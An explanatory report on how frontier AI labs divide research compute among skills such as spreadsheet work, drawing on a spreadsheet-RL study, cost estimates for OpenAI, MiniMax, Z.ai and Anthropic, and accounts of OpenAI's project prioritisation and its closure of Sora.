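# How AI labs divide their research spending among capabilities, and how competition shapes the choice

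## What does it mean for a lab to invest in a capability?

AI labs are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek are among the best known. They work on many capabilities at once, including coding, mathematics, science, office work and computer use. A capability, or skill, is a class of tasks that a model can do to a measurable standard, such as fixing software bugs or proving theorems. The work is expensive, largely because of compute, the chip time needed to train, test and run models, measured in operations or in money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from the research institute Epoch AI. Outsiders can make rough estimates of such totals, but they have a much harder time seeing how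 a lab divides the money among skills and how far its rivals influence the choice, partly because "spending on a skill" is hard to define.

### A lab that wants better spreadsheets

Suppose a lab wants its model to do better spreadsheet work. A user might supply a workbook and ask the model to delete every column whose header contains the word "description". This is simple for a person, but a program can easily get it wrong. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for such tasks and examined how it failed before training. In one failure, the model's code deleted matching columns as it found them. Each deletion shifted the later columns left, so the code skipped some columns or deleted the wrong ones.

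The lab can spend compute on this problem by training the model on workbook tasks, using chips that could be doing something else. It can also spend its researchers' time on finding out why the model fails and building better tools. Chi and colleagues, for instance, gave their model a ready-made command that deletes columns and handles the resulting shifts.

A lab can also invest in a capability by buying or generating data. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping OpenAI with a project code-named Mercury. They wrote prompts and built Excel forecasts like those banks use for restructurings and stock market listings. Each banker was expected to submit one forecast a week in the industry's usual format, including italics for percentages, and to fix any errors a reviewer found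 before the work went into OpenAI's systems. Other data is sold ready-made. The catalogue in Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* includes step-by-step recordings of professionals using office software, and Scale AI says it designs every dataset around a specific weakness of current models. This is a vendor's description of its own products, but it suggests that labs can buy data for narrow capabilities.

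Chi and colleagues instead generated their data from 18,855 discussion threads on a public Excel help forum. They had coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex produce finished workbooks from the questions and replies. After filtering out the failures, they had 5,928 tasks, each with a starting workbook, an instruction and a reference answer. They used compute for work that Mercury's bankers do by hand, so a lab can to some extent substitute one resource for another.

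Finally, the lab needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores an attempt at a task. Chi and colleagues' grader is a program that opens the edited workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the relevant cells with the reference answer. An attempt scores one if all of those cells match and zero otherwise. A banker's forecast is probably harder to grade, because layout and judgement matter as well as the numbers.

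### From pretraining to serving

How a lab uses these resources depends on the stage of a model's development. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has broad knowledge. It presumably knows a fair amount about spreadsheets, even if the lab never had them in mind, because people write about formulas and bookkeeping all over the internet.

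Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, though machine-made data is reducing the labour. One method is to train the model on worked examples from a particular field. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL environment is the simulated workspace that holds the tasks and the grader.

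Chi and colleagues' small training run lasted 60 steps. At each step the model tried 64 tasks, 16 times each, which comes to about 61,000 attempts over the whole run. The procedure compared every attempt's score with the average of its group of 16, then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score above it and the failures below. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns next to nothing from that task. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and that initial ability has to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining, worked examples or better tools.

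To find out whether any of this helped, a lab runs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Chi and colleagues used SpreadsheetBench, which consists of 912 tasks from online forums. Labs also keep their own benchmarks. OpenAI's investment banking benchmark includes tasks such as building a linked set of financial statements with proper formatting and citations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests than in real work, in some cases because the test questions were in the training data. So a lab could raise its benchmark score by more than it improves the skill its customers care about.

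All of this is development, as opposed to serving, which means running the finished model for customers. The compute used for development is called R&D compute. Part of it goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to other work, including scaling experiments, generating artificial data and basic research. The distinction between development and serving matters for the budget because the same chips can do either job, but spending on either can improve a model's skills. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more compute for that reasoning. A lab can therefore improve its model's spreadsheet results partly by spending more on each customer request, and this money would show up as a cost of serving.

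### General and targeted investment

General investment is spending that should improve many skills at once, such as a larger pretraining run or a more efficient training algorithm. Targeted investment pays for things that a lab builds or buys for one skill. For spreadsheets, these are the forum tasks, the column-deleting command, and the program that checks cells in Excel. A rough test is whether the lab would still have paid for them if it had no interest in spreadsheets.

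A lab can invest in a single skill or in general ability during both pretraining and post-training. It can add accounting documents to its pretraining data to improve one skill, and it can use post-training to teach a model to reason more carefully about everything. Labs also choose how much compute to put into each stage. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have put more time and compute into the final run, and probably did not because of market pressure. If so, competition can affect the mix of training methods as well as which skills labs invest in.

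Chi and colleagues' results give some idea of how the two kinds of investment combine. They started with a small general model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and it solved 12.0% of SpreadsheetBench tasks on its first try. Adding instructions and a working routine for spreadsheets raised this to 15.6%, and a fuller set of spreadsheet tools raised it to 19.3%. RL then brought it to 23.4%. Of the total gain of 11.4 percentage points, 7.3 came before the model had any spreadsheet training, so counting only training compute as investment in the skill would miss most of the improvement.

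General investment can produce similar scores. The largest Qwen3 model they tested has about eight times as many parameters as the small model and solved 17.6% without spreadsheet training. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored 23.3% in an earlier test by OpenAI, almost exactly what the small model scored after its spreadsheet training. These comparisons are loose because OpenAI's test used different spreadsheet software, outsiders don't know what o3 trained on, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly worse than one with 8 billion. Still, a lab that wants its models to handle spreadsheets better could reasonably consider either general investment or spreadsheet training, and in practice it will do both.

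### Why the cost of a skill has no clean definition

In March 2026 OpenAI released an Excel add-in that ran on its model GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), the company had worked with finance practitioners to improve the model, and the score on its investment banking benchmark had risen from 43.7% with GPT-5 to 87.3% with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. An intermediate model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had already reached 68.4%, as the table in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning* shows. Each new model probably combined general improvements with whatever OpenAI did for finance, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the finance work. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.4 without that work and compare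 the two, which would be expensive.

Accountants face the same problem whenever one process yields several products. They can count a product's incremental cost, which is what the company would save by dropping that product and keeping the others. They can count its stand-alone cost, which is what the product would cost if the company made nothing else. Or they can divide the shared costs among the products by some rule.

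The incremental and stand-alone costs of Chi and colleagues' model are very far apart. The incremental cost is about 40 hours of RL on four Nvidia H100 chips, plus the work of building the tasks, tools and grader. The stand-alone cost would also include pretraining Qwen3, the model the RL run started from. It could arguably include part of the cost of Claude Code and Codex, which wrote the reference answers. Assigning only part of the pretraining cost to spreadsheets would give a figure in between, but any rule for choosing that part is rather arbitrary. It could be based on spreadsheets' share of the training text, of customers' requests, or of revenue.

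Even the incremental cost can pay for gains in more than one capability, because training on one skill sometimes improves another, an effect that researchers call transfer. Chi and colleagues' model trained only on forum questions, yet its score on a separate set of professional tasks rose from 8.4% to 17.2%, with the largest gains in finance and none in real estate. A lab that recorded the whole run as spending on "general spreadsheet editing" would also have paid for some improvement in financial analysis. Investment in coding probably helps with spreadsheets too, because the model can write Python code when its spreadsheet tools are not enough.

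Company accounts do not show how much a lab spends on each capability, because they sort costs by business function. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Technical publications do not provide the missing information for spreadsheets either. Chi and colleagues note that the frontier labs have begun to build specialised spreadsheet agents with undisclosed methods, internal benchmarks and closed training pipelines.

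Even when nobody can name the total cost of a skill, one can often learn at least part of what a lab did specifically for it and what changed as a result.

### The claim in three parts

There is a simple explanation for why today's models are good at so many things. The leading labs have very large budgets and strong rivals, and this leads them to pursue superiority in many skills deliberately. The explanation is plausible, but it combines three statements that need different evidence:

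1. Large budgets make breadth affordable.
2. Rivalry makes breadth attractive.
3. The breadth that models show results from that spending.

It is unclear whether labs with more money train their models in more skills or put the extra money into larger general runs and serving more customers. Even well-funded labs can be short of compute. Anthropic states in its filing that it operates in an environment where "customer demand exceeds available compute", so an hour of compute used for spreadsheet practice is unavailable for other work. Chi and colleagues, however, needed very little compute. This is weak evidence, because their model was tiny by the standards of the leading labs and still failed more than three quarters of the tasks, but it suggests that a shortage of good experts, tasks and graders may limit the number of skills more than a shortage of chips does.

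It is harder to test whether rivalry makes breadth attractive, because labs also pursue useful skills to earn revenue from customers. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A lab with no competitors would presumably want that revenue too. Rivalry matters only if it changes what labs do, for example by making them enter a field sooner, or enter one they would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI certainly monitors its competitors. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the same banking benchmark, where The Decoder's table gives it 64.1%. Then in July 2026 the Grok assistant also got an Excel plug-in, according to Hale (2026), *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*. The dates are consistent with SpaceXAI, the lab behind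 Grok, responding to OpenAI, but also with both labs noticing independently that many people use Excel.

The statement about results could be false even if the other two are true. A lab might have the money for twenty skills, feel pressure to pursue all of them, and pay for each one, even though general training would have produced half of them anyway. Comparing models with and without the targeted work, as Chi and colleagues did on a small scale, would help test the statement.

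How much targeted spending explains also depends on whether the question is about a model's breadth (doing many things to a useful standard) or its superiority (doing them better than rival models). Labs pretrain on broadly similar text, so general training may well make all their models competent at spreadsheets without putting any of them ahead. In that case, targeted spending could explain a good deal of why one model leads another but relatively little of what models can do.

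## How large are the research budgets, and where does the compute go?

A lab's total research spending sets a ceiling on what it can spend on any one skill, but labs rarely publish that total. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's research spending comes from documents it gave to investors, which journalists later saw. MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic had to disclose some figures when they sold shares to the public. Nearly all of these figures concern compute, so they leave out other spending on a skill, such as hiring bankers to build spreadsheets.

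### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to inference (serving models to users). The final training runs of released models cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of the R&D compute spending.

The totals are based on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research figure amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is only one year's portion of the full cost. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. It then added research and training together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

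The two-year assumption has a fairly small effect. With three years, R&D compute would come to $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to about 8%. With one year, the share would be 12%. The quality of the documents is a bigger worry, because OpenAI gave them to investors in September 2024, when the numbers for the last quarter were still projections. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%, which Epoch AI finds plausible. The inference figure presumably excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, but that doesn't affect the research figure.

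Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. For that model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values (63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12) give about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and using all the high ones gives almost $1.2 billion, though the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

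For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated how many operations training took and converted that number to dollars. It assumed that OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the general models they were built on. That is a wide range for a kind of training that matters a great deal for skills such as mathematics and coding.

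The 10% figure also depends on the cutoff date for model releases, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Epoch AI counted models released up to March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release, which brought in GPT-4.5. Without that model, the final runs would have cost roughly $100 million, or 2% of R&D compute. The share could therefore vary a lot from year to year even if OpenAI didn't change how it does research.

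### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026 two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares that spending with the estimated cost of the labs' final training runs.

| Lab | R&D compute | Period of spending | Releases counted | Final runs' share |
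|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% |

The releases lag the spending by one quarter because a lab pays for the development of a model some months before the public sees it. To get from a model's training operations to dollars, Denain and Wu used this formula:

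cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, so dividing by it gives the chip-hours. For most models, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. They put utilisation at 15–35% for pretraining and for training on worked examples, and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

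Training a model with 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The estimate falls to $1.2 million at the favourable ends of the utilisation and price ranges, and rises to $5.6 million at the unfavourable ends. Converting operations to dollars therefore introduces almost a fivefold uncertainty, and for some models the number of operations is itself a guess.

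Denain and Wu handled this with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the assumed ranges. In each repetition they used the same utilisation and price for all models, since both depend largely on the market and the period. This seems right, because if they had drawn separate values for each model, the errors would have partly cancelled out and the result would have looked more precise than it is.

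The cost of reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. Cost rises as utilisation falls, so the same run would be two to five times as expensive under the second range. This probably changes the totals little if RL was a small part of these models' training, but it would greatly change an estimate of the RL cost of a single skill.

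The biggest uncertainty in MiniMax's share comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. They note that this is too low, because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove the research on Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but omits the hardware it owns.

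Errors this large make the ranking of the three labs unreliable. The conclusion that final runs took a minority of the money at all three is much safer.

The percentages also measure spending, not operations performed. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

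Denain and Wu also looked for an effect of competition. A lab that is behind can learn from the leaders' publications, from rumours, or just from knowing that something works, so it should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce another model's outputs, and counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three labs are too few to show whether competition has this effect.

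The size of the budgets may be more informative than the shares. MiniMax's R&D compute was about one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, yet it released both language models and a video generator. So a lab doesn't need a frontier budget to work on several different capabilities, at least if it can borrow from labs that have one. Matching the leaders in those capabilities presumably costs much more.

### Anthropic's accounts

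In its stock market filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times the figure for 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). This was more than half of its operating expenses of $12.65 billion. It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts this at 55% of revenue, compared with 201% a year earlier.

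Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate where the compute went:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

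Anthropic reported the figures in the first two rows, the second as its cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware calculated the $5.93 billion for research by subtracting the cost of revenue and its own estimate for free access from the total. The cost of revenue may include things other than compute, so serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill, and the $5.93 billion is a minimum.

By these figures, the research part grew from about half of the compute bill to about two thirds in a year, even though revenue grew fourteenfold. The bill rose by $6.6 billion, of which about $4.7 billion went to training, research and internal use. This may be because serving became cheaper relative to what customers pay, though Tom's Hardware suggests that the compute shortage also held down serving costs.

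OpenAI's 2024 figures imply a broadly similar division, with about 74% of compute going to R&D. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's R&D share includes the compute its own staff use to run Claude, whereas customers' use of Claude counts as a cost of serving. Staff use may be substantial. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

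Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add unaudited third-quarter results. Spending on compute and infrastructure came to $18.81 billion for the first nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first-half figure leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the previous six months.

Higher prices account for part of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. The quarter included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and Anthropic says this costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The spending figures therefore don't show that Anthropic used more compute in those three months than in the whole first half.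 How much of the quarter's compute went to research is unclear, because Tom's Hardware's breakdown ends in June.

The amended filing lists far larger sums for later years, with about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of this within twelve months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile. At the third-quarter rate, its bill for a year would be about $39 billion, so the contracts imply a large increase. But the contracts are not a research budget, because Anthropic can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers.

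Investors are covering part of the cost. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. At the midpoint, Anthropic would have raised about $59 billion. A day later Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a larger offering, which would bring in about $79 billion before fees. That is roughly two years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate, or little more than one year of the payments due next.

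Anthropic rents computing power from a competitor, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX disclosed in its stock market filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June. By October, the payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. These sums are income for SpaceX, not an estimate of what it spends on developing Grok. SpaceX could have trained its own models on the chips it chose to rent to a rival, which suggests that labs don't always use every available chip to outdo one another.

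### The share for safety

According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic reported in a September 2026 blog post that safety received 6% of its compute for AI R&D and 12% of its compute for "AI-driven R&D" during a sample week in July.

The two percentages have different denominators, and the newspaper defines neither. The first is presumably all the compute that Anthropic used to develop AI that week. If that includes large training runs, a big run in July would have lowered the percentage without reducing the compute for safety research. The second probably covers only research that AI systems carried out themselves, not experiments that staff designed and ran.

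If AI-driven work is part of all AI R&D, safety had a larger share of the work AI systems did than of the work people did. In that case, AI-driven work can't have used more than half of the R&D compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed the 6% that safety received in total. If it used a fifth, for example, safety would have received 2.4 percentage points of its 6% through AI-driven work. The other 3.6 points would be 4.5% of the compute used for the rest of R&D.

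Six per cent of Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion figure would be about $360 million for half a year. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the percentage covers a single week that Anthropic chose, and the dollar figure includes internal use that Anthropic may not count as AI R&D. The draft filing that Reuters saw in September contained no figure for safety research spending, though it acknowledged that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

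It's also unclear what counts as safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be classed as safety, product improvement, or both. Still, judging by the figures, Anthropic can sort at least a week of its research compute by purpose, so it could probably make a rough estimate for coding or mathematics too.

### What the totals can tell us about skills

None of these accounts and estimates breaks down research compute by skill, and Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute.

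A skill with its own model comes closest to being an exception. Outsiders can estimate what MiniMax spent on training its video generator, Hailuo 02, because it is separate from the company's language models. Denain and Wu put it at about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, but this is a rough estimate. Their overall share of 22.6% implies about $32 million for all final runs, and their median of $18 million for Hailuo 02 is more than half of that, not 40%. Medians of such skewed estimates don't have to add up, but the difference gives some idea of how precise they are.

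The Hailuo models also brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. Using the two percentages as evidence that labs spend more on the products that earn more would be partly circular, because Denain and Wu considered their estimate reasonable on the basis that it was close to the revenue share. They assumed that training budgets tend to follow commercial importance.

This method fails when several skills share one model, because they also share the cost of its final run. Separating final runs from other R&D doesn't help either, because both categories can include general and targeted investment. A final run, as Denain and Wu define it, includes post-training, where a lab may train particular skills. Other R&D compute pays for general scaling experiments, but also for synthetic data that may serve a single skill. If two labs each used 10% of their R&D compute on final runs, this breakdown would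 look the same for both, even if one used most of the rest to find better ways of pretraining and the other used it to generate and test tasks in coding and mathematics.

Much of the spending targeted at particular capabilities may not appear under compute. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, including $15.7 billion outside compute and infrastructure. That $15.7 billion covers salaries, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and donations, among other things. If Anthropic paid lawyers to write legal tasks for its models, it would probably include that money too.

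The totals give a sense of what a lab could afford. Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet training on a small model took 40 hours on four chips, or about $320 at $2 per chip-hour. A comparable effort on a frontier model would cost far more, but even at 100,000 times the price it would come to $32 million, about half a per cent of Anthropic's estimated research compute for six months. Anthropic could pay for dozens of such programmes and still have most of that compute left for general work. This supports the idea that a lab with a large budget can afford the compute to work on many capabilities. It doesn't show that Anthropic runs dozens of such programmes, or that it could find the experts and tasks for them.

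Labs could keep better records of their research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track, among other things, how much of their R&D spending goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. The proposal is meant to measure how far AI is automating AI research, but time records could also help show how labs divide their spending among skills. A month of a researcher's work on theorem proving is easier to assign to mathematics than a month of pretraining is to any single skill. Labs could also label computing jobs by skill, but they would need a separate category for experiments meant to improve everything at once, and that category might well be the largest.

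## Who decides which projects get compute, and what is cut when it runs short?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how the company prioritizes its research in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then explain the priorities to a research staff of about 500 and allocate compute to match.

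### From 300 projects to a few large bets

OpenAI's list of projects seems to range from the next frontier model to small experiments. A frontier model needs a large team, so many of the other projects must have only one or two people, unless researchers work on several at once. Chen said staff are very creative in making backroom deals for chips. The hardest part, he said, is telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now.

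The ranking divides only the compute that research gets. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that senior leaders set the split between research and products, and that a small team reassigns chips as projects end. A researcher can therefore lose compute because products need more or because Chen and Pachocki prefer other research, and may not be able to tell which.

These roles have changed somewhat. In March 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up oversight of safety and security to focus on raising money and securing data centres, according to The Information, cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Safety went to Chen, who ranks the research projects and is now also responsible for work that competes with them for chips. Fidji Simo, the head of product and business, went on sick leave that spring, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI hit by further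 round of management departures* (2026).

By June 2026, Chen was describing a more centralised procedure. He said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that OpenAI was trying to be more "directive" with compute. Leaders give large blocks of compute to three to five bets in each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can use to support projects they believe in or to adjust the amounts leaders have set.

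Chen named three top-level areas: pretraining, RL, and alignment and post-training. If each is one organisation, OpenAI has roughly 9 to 15 large bets. The areas are stages of training rather than skills such as coding or mathematics. Chen said that in each area OpenAI looks for ways to scale up its current methods and for new methods that might scale better. The largest research decisions therefore seem to concern investment in general training methods. A project to improve spreadsheet work would more likely get its compute from a manager's flexible pool, or as a small part of a larger RL bet, though Chen didn't say so.

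### The dispute over exploratory research

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving the company, according to Core Memory. He said in his farewell message that he wanted to explore types of research that were "hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*).

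The Financial Times then reported a wider complaint that exploratory research at OpenAI was losing out to ChatGPT (summarised in The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*). Researchers have to ask top leaders for computing "credits" before they start a project. Ten current and former employees said that teams outside the main language-model work were often refused, or given too little compute to test their ideas.

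Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn new information over time without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more compute. This led to a standoff with Pachocki, who thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising.

Chen replied to the Financial Times that foundational research "remains central" and still accounts for most of the company's compute. Both this and the complaint could be true if, for example, 60% of the compute went to foundational research, but nearly all of that went to better ways of training language models. A team working on something else might then not get enough chips for a proper test.

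It's also unclear what Chen counts as foundational. If "the company's compute" includes serving customers, half of it would equal 70% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2024. The proportions may have changed since, but on that reading "foundational" would probably have to include a lot of work on the main models.

Chen made a slightly different claim in December 2025, telling Core Memory that exploration gets more compute than training the final model. This is plausible, since final runs took a small share of R&D compute in 2024. But not all of the rest went to exploration, so we can infer very little from the comparison about how much compute was available for a project like Tworek's.

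The two sides may agree that OpenAI puts its main programme ahead of other projects, and disagree about whether it should. Chen said in the same interview that the other projects "have to be clearly number two". A former senior employee told the Financial Times of feeling like a "second-class citizen to the main bets".

To find out whether exploratory research lost ground, one would need each project's compute before and after the push on ChatGPT, with "exploratory" defined the same way throughout. OpenAI's spreadsheet might be enough, but outsiders don't have it. They have the recollections of ten people, some of whom may have spoken because their projects lost out, and a statement from an executive who has to recruit researchers. The answer could also depend on whether one measures exploratory research's share of spending or the amount it receives. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is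 about seven times its estimated spending for 2024, so exploratory research could have lost half its share and still have more than three times as much money.

Even with the full spreadsheet, we couldn't tell whether Pachocki was right to turn Tworek down, because every lab that is short of compute refuses some good projects and nobody yet knows whether this was one of them. Reasoning models were once an unpopular idea at OpenAI too. Chen told Latent Space that colleagues asked why the company should try something new when it had "a machine that works", and he gave Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, much of the credit for pushing the idea through. So an unorthodox project can get compute at OpenAI, but it probably needs a sponsor at the very top, which Tworek, a vice-president, apparently didn't have.

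### What OpenAI gave up with Sora

OpenAI was willing to drop its video generator, Sora, altogether. It presented the first Sora model in early 2024 and in September 2025 released an app that let people put themselves into short videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. By January 2026, however, downloads had fallen by 45%. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, the website and the API that let other companies' software use the model. The Disney deal ended before any money changed hands, according to Axios.

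Sora's website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, announced on 17 April that he was leaving OpenAI.

OpenAI continued its video research in a different form after closing the Sora app, although some accounts give the impression that it stopped entirely. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the Sora team would keep working on "world simulation research to advance robotics". A model that can predict how a scene will develop may also help a robot plan its movements. Brockman confirmed this focus in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and called robotics "still a little bit in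 the research phase". Neither Brockman nor the spokesperson said how many people or chips the team kept.

Axios reports that Sora was using significant compute but gives no figure. Since the research continued after the closure, much of the compute saved probably came from no longer generating videos for users.

Brockman gave Kantrowitz a mainly technical explanation. He said the Sora models are "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, which OpenAI builds in a very different way. His top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for those. He thought maintaining a separate kind of model as well was too much.

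OpenAI kept image generation, which seems to support this. Brockman said it runs on the GPT architecture, with different data but the same core technology. Image generation also strained OpenAI's compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which he complained that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research. If heavy chip use were enough reason to close a product, image generation would have been a candidate too.

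But the two products also differed commercially. Image generation was very popular within ChatGPT, while Sora was losing users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments. If Sora had been earning a lot of money, OpenAI might well have kept it despite the separate technology. MiniMax, with a far smaller budget, kept a video generator that earned almost a third of its revenue. OpenAI could presumably have afforded Sora, but it had other uses for the chips that it valued more.

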